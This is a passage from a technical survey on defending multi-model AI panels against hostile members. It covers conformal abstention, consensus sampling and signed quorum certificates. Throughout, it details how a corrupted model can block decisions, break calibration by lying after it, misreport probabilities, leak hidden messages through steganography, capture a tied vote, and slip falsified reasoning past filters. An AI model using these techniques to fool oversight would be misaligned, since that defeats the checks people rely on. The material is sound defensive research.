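In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71, enough to declare consensus at once, while a score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and ends the debate without consensus. A score of 0.65 would add about 1.50, so two in a row would just reach the upper limit. Having separate labels for no consensus and a capped debate is useful because only the first means the evidence points to continuing disagreement. But the algorithm returns a combined answer with every label, so the answer is withheld only if the surrounding software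 acts on the label.

The evidence for this rule comes largely from simulations. With artificial scores, the rule identified the true state of the debate about 98% of the time and took about 2.5 rounds. Morandi chose the score distributions to produce roughly those round counts, so the simulation shows how the rule behaves when a judge is informative, but does not test whether real judges are informative.

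In a small test with real models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 MMLU questions. On GSM8K, the rule stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.0% for a simple vote, a difference that could be due to chance. On MMLU, it ran to the eighth round on 99.5% of questions and used 32 model calls per question, while a simple vote used three and was about as accurate. The judge's scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.93 in the calibration debates when the group was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. Morandi did not test corrupted members and notes that one could mislead the judge by making a wrong answer look like consensus.

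### What one member can do to the average

Neither of the two main studies tested a corrupted member, but a margin theorem from Wang and colleagues can be used to estimate its effect, although they do not apply it to attacks. They prove that if each member i changes its probability for any option by at most εᵢ, the leading option stays ahead as long as its lead is greater than 2(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + w₃ε₃). A corrupted member can change its probability for an option by up to 1, so with three equal weights it can move the average by up to one third. The leading option must therefore lead by more than two thirds for the theorem to guarantee that it stays ahead.

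Suppose two honest members assign probabilities of 0.7 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "safe", and the third assigns 1 to "unsafe". The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, a lead of 0.6. If an attacker takes over the third member and assigns 1 to "safe" instead, "safe" wins by 0.53 to 0.47. In a group of seven with equal weights, any lead greater than two sevenths, or about 0.29, would be enough to prevent one member from reversing the result this way. These calculations assume that the corrupted member changes only its own probabilities. If it also persuades honest members to change theirs during the debate, the required lead grows.

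It is much easier for a corrupted member to stop the system from acting than to change the leading option. With α at 5%, every cut-off that Wang and colleagues report for their main group of three models is below one third, so one member can keep a rival option on the shortlist by giving it a probability of 100%. Usually far less is enough. In the final round, a member could keep a rival on the list by giving it about 1% in law or 8% in physics, even if the other two gave it nothing, and it would look cautious rather than hostile. Mathematics is the only subject where it would need as much as 78%.

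Low cut-offs make it easy for a corrupted member to block an answer but harder for it to push through a wrong one. To get the system to act on a wrong answer, the corrupted member needs the right answer to fall off the shortlist. This happens only if the two honest members' probabilities for the right answer add up to less than about 1% in law, or less than 78% in mathematics. In mathematics, for example, if each honest member gave the right answer 0.35 and spread the rest over many options, a corrupted member could leave a wrong answer alone on the shortlist by giving it a probability of 1. The designer faces the same trade-off as with a quorum, even though the shortlist method doesn't count votes.

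ProbeGuard can also fail because of the texts it retrieves. Its control tests showed that the documents' content changes answers, so an attacker who planted false medical texts might make the copies abandon a right answer. An attacker could also help a shared error pass the check by planting texts that support it. Wang, Wang and Yang did not test either attack.

### When peers start lying after the calibration

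Both guarantees require future cases to behave like the calibration cases. A member that answers honestly during calibration and lies afterwards breaks this condition, even if the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answering alone, with a target of 90%. They then showed the models an invented conversation in which every peer gave the same wrong answer.

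When the peers were wrong, the shortlists contained the right answer only 74% of the time. The figure stayed above 93% when the peers were right or their answers were mixed, so seeing other answers does not alone explain the drop. Pooling the four models did not help, because all four read the same false messages and moved in the same direction. On questions where the right answer had only just made the pool's shortlist, the figure fell from 87% to 47%.

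The rule for when to act also failed sometimes. On questions where the false messages changed the pool's leading answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time instead of referring the question. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the rate was 71.4%. That model was also the most confident when it answered alone, so confidence before an attack did not indicate resistance. How often a model switched to its peers' wrong answer predicted resistance much better, and a designer can measure that before choosing members.

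As in the earlier conformity tests, each model read six wrong messages, a harsher attack than one corrupted member can mount. Hu and Su also calibrated the models without peers. Wang and colleagues calibrated on debates, which included cases where honest members had misled one another, so their cut-offs might be more robust. Their guarantee would still not cover a member that started lying after calibration.

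Recalibrating with lying peers present restored the rate at which shortlists included the right answer to 90%, but mostly by making them longer. The system then acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it had no wrong peers. To recalibrate this way, a designer would also have to know in advance what the attack would look like. Monitoring the average rate may not reveal the problem. When only a tenth of the questions were attacked, the average fell from 90.1% to 86.0%, although the shortlists for the attacked questions missed the right answer almost half the time.

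### Protecting the calibration itself

An attacker can also corrupt the calibration data. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes false scores that are too low, which make shortlists too short and can exclude the right answer, from false scores that are too high, which make shortlists too long. With 199 calibration questions and α at 5%, for example, q is the tenth-highest score. If an attacker changes only ten scores to 1, q becomes 1 and the cut-off falls to 0. Every option then stays on every shortlist, so the system never acts.

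*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for organisations, such as hospitals, that calibrate a shared model without sharing their records. Each sends a summary of how its scores are distributed, and the method excludes the summaries that lie farthest from their nearest neighbours. Shortlists then come close to the target as long as honest contributors outnumber corrupted ones and have enough data. A corrupted contributor can avoid exclusion by staying close to the others, but this limits how far it can move the result. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) instead divides the calibration data into separate parts, makes a shortlist from each and keeps the options that appear on most of the shortlists.

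Not every method of this kind protects against attacks that aim to block decisions. Kang and colleagues prove that the share of shortlists containing the right answer can't end up far above or far below the target, which also limits attacks that lengthen the shortlists. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) certifies protection against an attacker that tries to remove the right answer from the shortlist, but not against one that tries to lengthen it. Protecting the calibration data also doesn't protect against a member that behaves well until calibration is over.

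The group could instead give each member its own calibrated shortlist and keep only the options that appear on more than half of the shortlists, which would limit the influence of that kind of member. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if each shortlist misses the right answer with probability at most α, the combined one misses it with probability at most 2α. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) notes that the individual shortlists may depend on one another in any way, so shared errors do not invalidate the guarantee.

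Neither work considers a corrupted member, but the same reasoning extends to one in a group of three. If the corrupted member always leaves out the right answer, the combined shortlist misses it only if at least one of the two honest shortlists does. This happens with probability at most 2α, or 10% when α is 5%. The corrupted member also cannot add an option unless an honest member lists it. Both protections require that the honest members not read the corrupted member's messages, which could change their shortlists. The group would therefore lose whatever it gains from debate, and no one has yet tested how often such a system would have to refer a question.

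### Handing the question to a person

Both main systems rely on a person to handle the questions on which they withhold an answer, which are usually harder than average. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a panel of models decided how real-world bets had turned out. Its unanimous, high-confidence answers covered nearly half of the questions and were right 97.87% of the time, while the best method was right on 83.43% of all questions. The models would therefore have been right on only about 70% of the questions left for people, some of which were probably hard for people too.

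The material a system passes on to a person can help or mislead them. In law, Wang and colleagues' shortlists kept an average of 6.9 of the ten options, so a lawyer would have received nearly every question with few options removed. ProbeGuard passes on the documents that challenged the answer, but Wang, Wang and Yang have not tested whether clinicians find them useful. They cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model. A shortlist without the right answer could mislead a pharmacist in the same way, so the software might have the pharmacist enter their own judgement before it shows the list.

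A corrupted member can also overload people by causing too many referrals. Wang and colleagues' system referred 12.8% of physics cases. If one member gave a rival option a probability of 25% in every round, that option would stay above the cut-off and the system would refer every case. The designer can detect this by recalculating each shortlist with each member left out in turn and recording whose probabilities most often prevent a decision. Automatically removing that member would have the same drawback as filtering, because a lone dissenter may be right.

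## Can abstention limit harm when some models are hostile?

A calibrated abstention rule loses its guarantee if a member behaves well during calibration and gives false answers afterwards. Consensus sampling, the method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), avoids this problem because it needs no calibration. It compares the probabilities that several models assign to a complete answer, and abstains if it can't find an answer to which enough of them assign a high probability. Hostile models cannot push harm above the method's limit by favouring harmful answers, but they can make the system abstain more often.

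### Harm that nobody can see in the answer

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for harms that inspection may miss. For example, a model could plant a security flaw in a long program, or hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture of a horse, a technique called steganography. Some hiding schemes provably leave no trace that an efficient inspector could find. Voters, evaluators and filters that judge an answer by its content would let such an answer through.

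The models' probabilities can still reveal a hidden message. To hide a number, a model has to pick one of the few pictures that encode it, so it gives that picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. If two models independently produced the same long answer, a user could trust it even if one of them were hostile, because the other would have given it anyway. Exact matches are very rare, so consensus sampling instead checks whether other models would have given the answer with a similar probability.

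This check also rejects an excellent answer that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept that drawback because the model that gives such an answer might be the hostile one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it seemed the best-designed option. It emerged years later that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it.

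### Two safe models and a hostile one

The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. A model is safe here if it is very unlikely to give a harmful answer to the request. The algorithm works even if the designer does not know which models are safe.

In each attempt, it picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer y from it. It then looks up the probability that every model gives to y, and accepts y with probability

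(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects y, it tries again, and after R rejections it abstains.

Suppose two safe models and one hostile model choose among two acceptable replies, a and b, and one harmful reply, u. The designer sets s to 2.

| Reply | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Drawn | Accepted if drawn | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
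| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 36.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 30.0% | 66.7% | 20% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm never returns u, the hostile model's answer, because the two smallest probabilities for it are both 0. The hostile model can still make the algorithm abstain more often. One attempt abstains 55% of the time, compared with 5% if the third model had copied the first. With five attempts, the abstention rate falls to 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

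The hostile model can also influence the choice between a and b. The safe models give b an average probability of 45%. If the hostile model puts all its probability on b, b makes up 64% of the returned answers. This matters if b is a mistake that the safe models sometimes make.

### Why the risk is limited

In the example, the chance that one attempt returns a given reply is the average of that reply's two smallest probabilities, such as (0 + 0.5)/2 = 25% for reply a. This holds in general because the chance of drawing a reply y is the average of all k of its probabilities, which cancels the denominator of the acceptance formula.

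The limit on harm follows from this. Take any set of harmful answers, and the s models least likely to give one of them. For each harmful answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the average over those particular s models. Adding this up over all the harmful answers shows that one attempt returns one of them with a probability no higher than the average risk of those s models. R attempts can multiply this by at most R, so

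risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The proof doesn't require a majority of safe models, agreement between the safe models or a definition of harm. If each safe model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests and R is 5, the system gives one at most once in 2,000 requests, whatever probabilities the hostile model assigns.

The guarantee is useful against rare, deliberate harm, such as a hidden message, but not against common errors that honest models share. If honest panellists misjudge 20% of prescriptions, it allows a risk of up to 100% over five attempts. Kalai and colleagues also expect it to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

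Allowing more attempts makes the system answer more often, but it doesn't change the mix of answers to a particular request, because every attempt follows the same rule. A hostile model can change that mix by suppressing acceptable answers. Suppose the safe models in the example each give u a probability of 1%, one taking it from a and the other from b, while the hostile model still puts all its probability on u. One attempt then returns an answer 46% of the time and u 1% of the time, so u makes up 2.2% of returned answers, about twice its share under the safe models.

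Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Any rule that abstains no more often but returns a different mix of answers must return some answer more often. That answer could be harmful, and the s models least likely to give it could be the safe ones, so the rule could only guarantee a weaker limit on risk.

### What the guarantee assumes

The limit applies to each request separately. A pharmacy that processes 2,000 prescriptions a day, with a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 for each, could expect up to one harmful answer a day. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes the same problem in a related copyright guarantee, which does not protect against a user who sends many prompts.

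Hostile models can also leak a hidden message a little at a time over several replies. Kalai and colleagues show that these models have no more influence than if they saw R answers drawn from the safe models and chose to return one of them or none. With R = 4, they have five options, so each reply can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. Leaking a 67-bit card number would therefore take at least 29 replies.

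Kalai and colleagues also assume that the system can both draw answers from each model and look up its true probabilities. A hostile member run by another organisation could break this assumption by always producing u but reporting a probability of 0 for it. If each safe model gives u one chance in a billion, the average of the two smallest figures is three quarters of the average of all three, so the algorithm accepts u 75% of the time it draws it. A single attempt therefore has a 25% chance of returning u, far above the limit. The pharmacy could prevent this by running all the models itself.

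### How hostile models force an abstention

Kalai and colleagues write Z for the chance that one attempt returns an answer. All R attempts fail with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ,

because each attempt is independent of the others. Z depends on the overlap of the safe models, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any of them gives. In the three-option example, the overlap is 0.5 for a plus 0.4 for b, or 0.9. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no answers in common have an overlap of 0.

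If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. When the models are ranked by the probability they give to an answer, only k − s rank above the s-th smallest, so any group of k − s + 1 models includes one at or below that position. The s-th smallest probability is therefore at least as large as the smallest in the group. A safe majority is large enough to form such a group, so the s-th smallest probability is at least the safe models' overlap on that answer. The average of the s smallest probabilities is at least 1/s of the s-th smallest, and adding up over all answers gives the result. In the example, the bound is 0.9/2 = 0.45, which equals Z, so no hostile strategy could have caused more abstentions.

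Without a safe majority, hostile models can make the system abstain every time. If s of them give probability 0 to everything the safe models would answer, the s smallest probabilities are always 0 and the algorithm rejects every draw. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Adam Kalai (2025) described a version with two models in which the system's risk is at most a multiple of the better model's risk. One hostile model can block every answer in that version, much as a corrupted voter can block a decision when the quorum is high.

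Choosing s therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing a quorum. With seven models and s set to 2, the limit on harm holds with up to five hostile models, but two hostile models can make the group abstain. Raising s to 5 increases the number needed to force abstention to five, but the limit on harm then holds only with up to two hostile models.

### Thirty pictures with hidden numbers

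Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 random bits. Two safe sources produced nearly random strings, and a hostile one set some of the bits to a secret. A one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings by chance, so the algorithm is unlikely to reject a string that contains it. Longer secrets were much rarer in the output. If the safe sources had been identical, an 8-bit secret would appear in 0.8% of the returned strings and a 16-bit one in 0.003%, according to the formula.

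The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that can generate images, on 30 short descriptions such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. The table shows the results for s = 2, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the abstention rate the formula predicts.

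| Attempts (R) | Abstained | Predicted | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 50% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 25% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 12.5% | 0% (0–12%) |
| 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 6.25% | 0% (0–12%) |

Choosing a source at random would have returned a hidden number a third of the time. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile one gave probability 0 to every image except its own. Together, these facts make Z one half, and the predictions follow from that. The results fit the predictions, but the true abstention rate with four attempts is probably about 6% rather than zero.

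The hostile source used a simple strategy, putting all its probability on one image at a time and not imitating the other sources. This matters less here than in tests of filters, because the proof also covers subtler strategies. An ordinary image encodes a given 67-bit number with probability about 1 in 2⁶⁷, and R attempts can raise this at most R-fold. The greater weakness is that both safe sources were the same model, so the test did not measure how much different models overlap.

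### Why long answers rarely overlap

Small differences in style can add up until two harmless models' probability distributions over long answers barely overlap. Suppose two models write identically except when they choose between two equally good phrasings. One picks the first phrasing with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Their overlap is 0.9 for one such choice, about 0.31 for 100 independent choices, and about 0.001 for 1,000. If a hostile third model gives probability 0 to everything they write, five attempts at a text with 1,000 such choices would end in abstention more than 99% of the time.

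Real models may lose overlap more slowly because their later choices depend on earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that once a text has begun with a convention, such as a style of punctuation, a good model tends to continue it. They still call low overlap a crucial limitation.

Comparing the models one word at a time avoids most abstentions but weakens the guarantee. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced the forerunner of consensus sampling in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They trained two models on separate halves of a dataset, so that each copyrighted work appeared in only one half. Their combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and then rescales the results.

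They applied this rule to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using two language models with 350 million parameters each. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. On average, the guarantee let an output's probability rise by a factor of 2^0.228, or about 1.17, per token. Over 100 average tokens, the factor grows to about 7 million. The guarantee can still rule out copying a long passage, because the chance of producing one by accident is far below one in 7 million, but it offers little protection against a short harmful instruction in a long reply.

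### Making safe models more alike

Kalai and colleagues suggest restricting the system to tightly specified answers, such as yes/no decisions, chemical formulas or factual names. Developers could also run one model under several sets of instructions, each meant to prevent a different kind of harm. Another proposal is to use a small model that is unlikely to hide anything. Larger models could give it short hints, check its answer, or learn to write like it.

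Kalai and colleagues' last proposal is to relax the acceptance rule by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the limit on harm by 2ᴸ. With L at 10 and five attempts, the limit rises from 5 times the safe models' average risk to 5,120 times. They argue that real attackers may do much less damage than the worst case, because attackers might not know what the safe models would write. They did not test any of these proposals.

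Vyas and colleagues provide some evidence that developers can increase overlap deliberately. They trained image generators with the same sequence of random noise, so the generators produced similar pictures. Their filter then removed only 3.5% of the output, and none of 2,000 sampled images reproduced either of the two pictures they had planted in the training data.

Restricting answers to a few options creates a different problem, because harmful answers are then seldom rare. Suppose two identical honest panellists each have a 10% chance of calling a dangerous prescription "safe", and a hostile third always calls it "safe". The honest panellists' distributions overlap completely, so the system usually answers, but 18% of its answers are "safe". Long answers have the opposite problem, because a particular hidden message may be extremely unlikely under the safe models, but so is any particular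 acceptable answer.

### A test on real text

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on panels of four fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B. All the copies learned to sort voice-assistant commands by what the user wanted and to answer medical questions. Some learned the medical task from harmful answers and the others from sound ones. The algorithm had up to 20 attempts per request.

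| Harmful and sound copies | s | Commands answered, of 360 | Medical questions answered, of 80 | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 326 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 325 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 360 | 78 | 1 |

With s at 1, the system answered about 90% of the commands, which required a fixed format, but almost none of the medical questions, which called for free text. At that setting, a single model can block an answer by assigning it a low probability. With s at 3, an answer has a good chance of passing if just two of the four models assign it similar probabilities, and the system answered nearly everything.

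That last result probably overstates how well the method works. The three sound copies were trained on the same data and differed only in their random training seed, so they should overlap far more than models from different companies. The formal limit also guaranteed little. The sound copies gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the medical questions on average, so with 20 attempts the limit would allow a risk of up to 83%. The system did much better than that, but the theorem does not explain why.

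In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin every reply with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Both were trained to end every reply with a joke. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because no complete reply was likely under both models. A token-by-token rule that used the smaller of the two models' probabilities at each step could omit words on which the models differed and keep the rest of the reply. None of its 320 replies had a label, and 305 had the joke.

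The token-by-token rule was less reliable when harmful copies outnumbered sound ones three to one. It answered all 80 medical questions, but 13 of the answers were harmful. A variant that uses the original model's probabilities when the copies disagree gave 3 harmful answers, though it depends on the original model being safe.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical, because a system used for mathematics or medical diagnosis has to give answers. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which makes the same R attempts but keeps a record of rejected answers. If every attempt fails, the algorithm shortlists up to s answers that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave that answer, then returns the answer with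 the highest total.

In the three-option example with one attempt, this method returns whatever it draws, so it returns the harmful reply u a third of the time. Picking a model at random would do no worse. With five attempts, the system needs the fallback only 5% of the time, but returns u in about a third of those cases. The final step helps the attacker here because k − s is 1, so it ranks the shortlist by the single largest probability, and the hostile model has given u a probability of 1.

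The paper reports that Reliable Consensus Sampling did much better than the original in simulations. The safe models used probabilities from Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and the hostile models used altered versions of those probabilities. The main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of requests for which the final answer came from a safe model. When fewer than half the models were hostile, the safe rate was 82.9% for Reliable Consensus Sampling and 20.4% for the original. In the collusion test, where hostile models worked together to give acceptable answers very low probabilities, the rates were 67.9% and 1.5%.

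The safe rate counts every abstention as a failure. The table shows abstentions and answers from hostile models separately. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from a hostile model | Abstention | Safe models' share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under half hostile | Original | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Under half hostile | Reliable | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 | 82.9 |
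| Half hostile | Original | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 57.6 |
| Half hostile | Reliable | 81.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 81.5 |
| Collusion | Original | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Collusion | Reliable | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 | 67.9 |

When the original method answered, its answers came from safe models about 72% of the time, but only 8.5% of the time under collusion. Reliable Consensus Sampling had a higher share of answers from safe models in every setting. But because it never abstained, it also returned about twice as many answers from hostile models in the first and last settings.

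### Does collusion break the original limit?

The 8.5% figure does not refute the original risk bound, because the bound is about an answer's content, while the safe rate depends only on which model produced it. A hostile model that copies a safe one gives equally harmless answers, yet each one lowers the safe rate. Nobody in the study judged whether the returned answers were harmful.

The bound also applies to answers drawn by a hostile model, because in any one attempt the algorithm returns a particular answer no more often than the safe models would on average. The bound would fail only if the algorithm returned harmful answers more than R times as often as the s safest models give them, and the study did not measure this. When half the models were hostile, s was also larger than the number of safe models, so the bound did not guarantee protection against all the hostile models.

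By colluding to suppress acceptable answers, hostile models can still increase the share of harmful ones among those the system returns, as in the example where u rose from 1% to 2.2%. The increase can be much greater when Z is small. The total risk then stays within the limit because the system rarely answers, but a larger share of the answers users see would be harmful.

### A gap in the proof for the reliable version

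*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also claims a limit on harm for the method that always answers. Its proof adds a term to the original bound for the fallback:

(1 − Z)ᴿ × (chance that the fallback returns a harmful answer).

The paper argues that Z is greater than 0, so this term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z stays above some fixed value. If Z is 0.45, 20 attempts all fail about 6 times in a million. But if Z is 0.001, even 100 attempts all fail 90% of the time. The proof sets no lower limit on Z, and Z can become tiny when answers are long. The proof therefore needs an assumption about overlap that the original limit on harm does not require.

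The term (1 − Z)ᴿ, the original method's abstention rate, was not negligible in the paper's results. It averaged 71.8% with fewer than half the models hostile and 83.0% under collusion. The reliable version had to use its fallback equally often, so most of its answers had no proven limit on harm.

The fallback worked well against the simulated attackers. Judging by the difference between the two methods' safe rates, the fallback chose an answer from a safe model about 87% of the time in the first setting and 80% when the attackers colluded. An attacker designed to exploit the final ranking step could probably lower these figures by giving its own answer a very high probability.

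The paper also suggests a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. Under a separate feedback method, if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system stops drawing answers to similar requests from the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the models this method singled out were hostile.

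Whether always answering is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than an abstention. If fewer than half the models are hostile and all their answers are harmful, the original method has the lower expected loss once a harmful answer causes about eight times the loss of an abstention, or five times under collusion. The pharmacy that loses 100 units from a wrong answer and 5 from a referral would lose 11.4 units per prescription with the original method and 17.1 with the reliable one. Referring every prescription to the pharmacist would reduce the loss to 5.

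## What can a signed quorum certify?

A pharmacy may have to show an inspector, months later, how its panel decided on a prescription. If one program counts the votes and stores only the winner, the inspector has to trust that program. Digital signatures remove that need. Each member signs its vote with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A quorum certificate is a set of signatures on the same decision from enough different members.

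Protocols that tolerate up to f corrupted members commonly require 2f + 1 signers, so at least f + 1 signers are honest. In a group of ten with two corrupted members, a certificate needs five signatures, at least three of them from honest members. A valid certificate can therefore support a verdict that five of the eight honest members rejected.

### Reasons, verdict or abort

Members have to sign identical data to form a certificate, but models that agree rarely write identical text. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and colleagues designed a protocol called H-CSC to address this. Each member submits a verdict on a claim, the evidence it used and a short written rationale. An encoder model then turns each submission into a list of numbers that defines a direction. Texts with similar meanings should have similar directions.

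H-CSC takes the most common verdict and searches its supporters for a set of at least five with similar reasons, meaning that one submission lies within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of all the others in the set. In a group of ten with two corrupted members, the round then ends in one of three ways.

| Outcome | When it happens | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to reasons | At least five members share the leading verdict and give similar reasons | The verdict, a numerical summary of the reasons and five signatures |
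| Commitment to the verdict | At least five members share the leading verdict and it is ahead by a vote, but their reasons differ too much | The verdict, the vote counts and five signatures |
| Abort | Neither condition holds, or fewer than five signatures arrive | A stated cause, without a certificate |

A pharmacist could tell from the stated cause of an abort whether the panel was divided or signatures were missing, but not why they were missing. The corrupted members in the tests always signed, so missing signatures never caused an abort. The tests therefore don't show how often an attacker could block a decision by refusing to sign.

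A quorum of five out of ten does not by itself rule out two conflicting certificates, so H-CSC relies on all honest members receiving the same submissions and signing only once per round. The honest members then calculate the same digest, a short code that changes completely if any of the data changes, and no other digest can collect the three honest signatures it needs. Xu and colleagues assume that the network delivers the same submissions to all of them, and they simulated the signatures in software.

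### How two votes captured a tie

The main test used 50 claims about the climate. Each group had eight honest and two corrupted members, all running GPT-4o mini, and each member judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The corrupted members either answered without seeing the honest members' answers or read them first.

On one claim, five honest members answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". Both corrupted members, acting blind, also answered "support", which tied the vote at five to five. H-CSC broke ties in a fixed order with "support" first. The five supporters gave similar enough reasons, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict with two corrupted members among the five signers. Without the tie-break, the attack would have needed a third corrupted vote.

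H-CSC had checked for a lead only when committing to a verdict alone, not when committing to reasons. Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines that require a lead of at least one vote in both cases. When the corrupted members acted blind, the share of rounds that ended in a commitment fell from 90% to 88%. The difference was one round in 50, the one with the captured tie, so the fix prevented no sound commitments in this test. The attack can still do harm, because the same two votes now force an abort on a claim that the honest majority would otherwise have decided.

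A one-vote lead also doesn't guarantee that the winner has the most honest support. Suppose four honest members answer "insufficient", three answer "support" and one answers "refute". Two corrupted votes for "support" put it ahead by five to four, which is enough for a certificate. A three-vote lead would guarantee that the winner has the most honest support, because it would still lead by at least one vote after subtracting both corrupted votes. The table shows how often the group committed at each minimum lead.

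| Minimum lead | Corrupted members blind | Corrupted members read first |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 90% | 92% |
| 1 vote | 88% | 92% |
| 2 votes | 86% | 84% |
| 3 votes | 72% | 64% |

Requiring the full guarantee instead of a one-vote lead aborts another 16% to 28% of all rounds. The two conditions used different mixes of attacks, so the difference between the two columns doesn't show that reading first makes an attack stronger. For example, false causal claims made up 25% of the blind attacks and 41% of those made after reading.

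### Why checking reasons cannot add commitments

Xu and colleagues prove that when a vote count is too close to guarantee that the verdict has the most support among honest members, a protocol that also examines reasons can't guarantee it either.

In a group of ten, similar reasons alone can give this guarantee only if at least seven members have them. Two of the seven may be corrupted, which leaves five, the smallest majority of the eight honest members. But those seven also share a verdict, so at most three members can hold any other, and the shared verdict leads by at least four votes. A protocol that required a lead of three votes, without comparing reasons, would commit to the same verdict.

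In the test, the two methods committed on the same claims, which were 72% of claims with blind attackers and 64% with attackers that read first. A larger test would not show a difference, because this result follows from counting. Certifying reasons can therefore add only to what the record contains. Under the seven-member rule, it did so in 34% of rounds with blind attackers and 28% with attackers that read first. The other commitments covered only the verdict.

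### False reasons behind an accepted verdict

A record of reasons is useful only if the protocol keeps false ones out. The main test rarely checked this, because its corrupted members mostly voted against the leading honest verdict and so fell outside the group whose reasons H-CSC compares. Xu and colleagues therefore created attacks in which corrupted members gave the leading honest verdict and cited real evidence but falsified their reasoning. Some attacks changed the scope of the conclusion, such as its time span or the strength of a cause. Others replaced the argument with one that the evidence did not support.

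In a pilot on ten claims, 70% to 100% of these attacks got into the set of similar reasons, depending on attack type, and all ten commitments included false reasoning. One attacker answered "refute" but wrote in its rationale that the evidence supported the claim.

Honest members differed more from one another than attackers needed to deviate, so a tighter similarity limit would not have solved the problem. The median honest submission was 0.53 radians from the centre of the honest group, and one in ten was more than 0.99 away. The median attack was 0.58 to 0.85 away, depending on its type. A limit that keeps 90% of honest submissions would therefore admit more than half of the attacks of every type. A tighter limit makes H-CSC fall back more often on certifying the verdict alone, without filtering the signers.

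Xu and colleagues' comparison of five filters suggests that a filter can work on such varied free text, although they conclude that none can. The table shows how many attacks each filter caught when set to reject 5% of honest submissions. The ranges cover attackers with and without instructions to imitate honest writing.

| Filter | Altered scope | Replaced argument |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encoder directions | 0–2% | 6–8% |
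| Overlap in words | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 10–30% | 40–50% |
| Model trained to detect contradictions | 25% | 5% |

The first three rows come from 200 attacks on 50 claims, and the last two from 40 attacks on ten claims. Of the five, the word filter is the simplest that showed any real ability to catch attacks. It lists the words that appear in more than half of the other submissions, then divides the number of words a submission shares with that list by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A submission with a low score is suspicious. The encoder probably did worse because it is trained to treat different wordings of the same idea alike, so it can miss a small change such as "may cause" to "causes".

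Word overlap also suits signing, because every member gets exactly the same result. When Xu and colleagues encoded the same texts again, some of the numbers changed in the seventh decimal place. Rounding removes most such differences, but if two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, honest members calculate different digests and may be unable to form a certificate.

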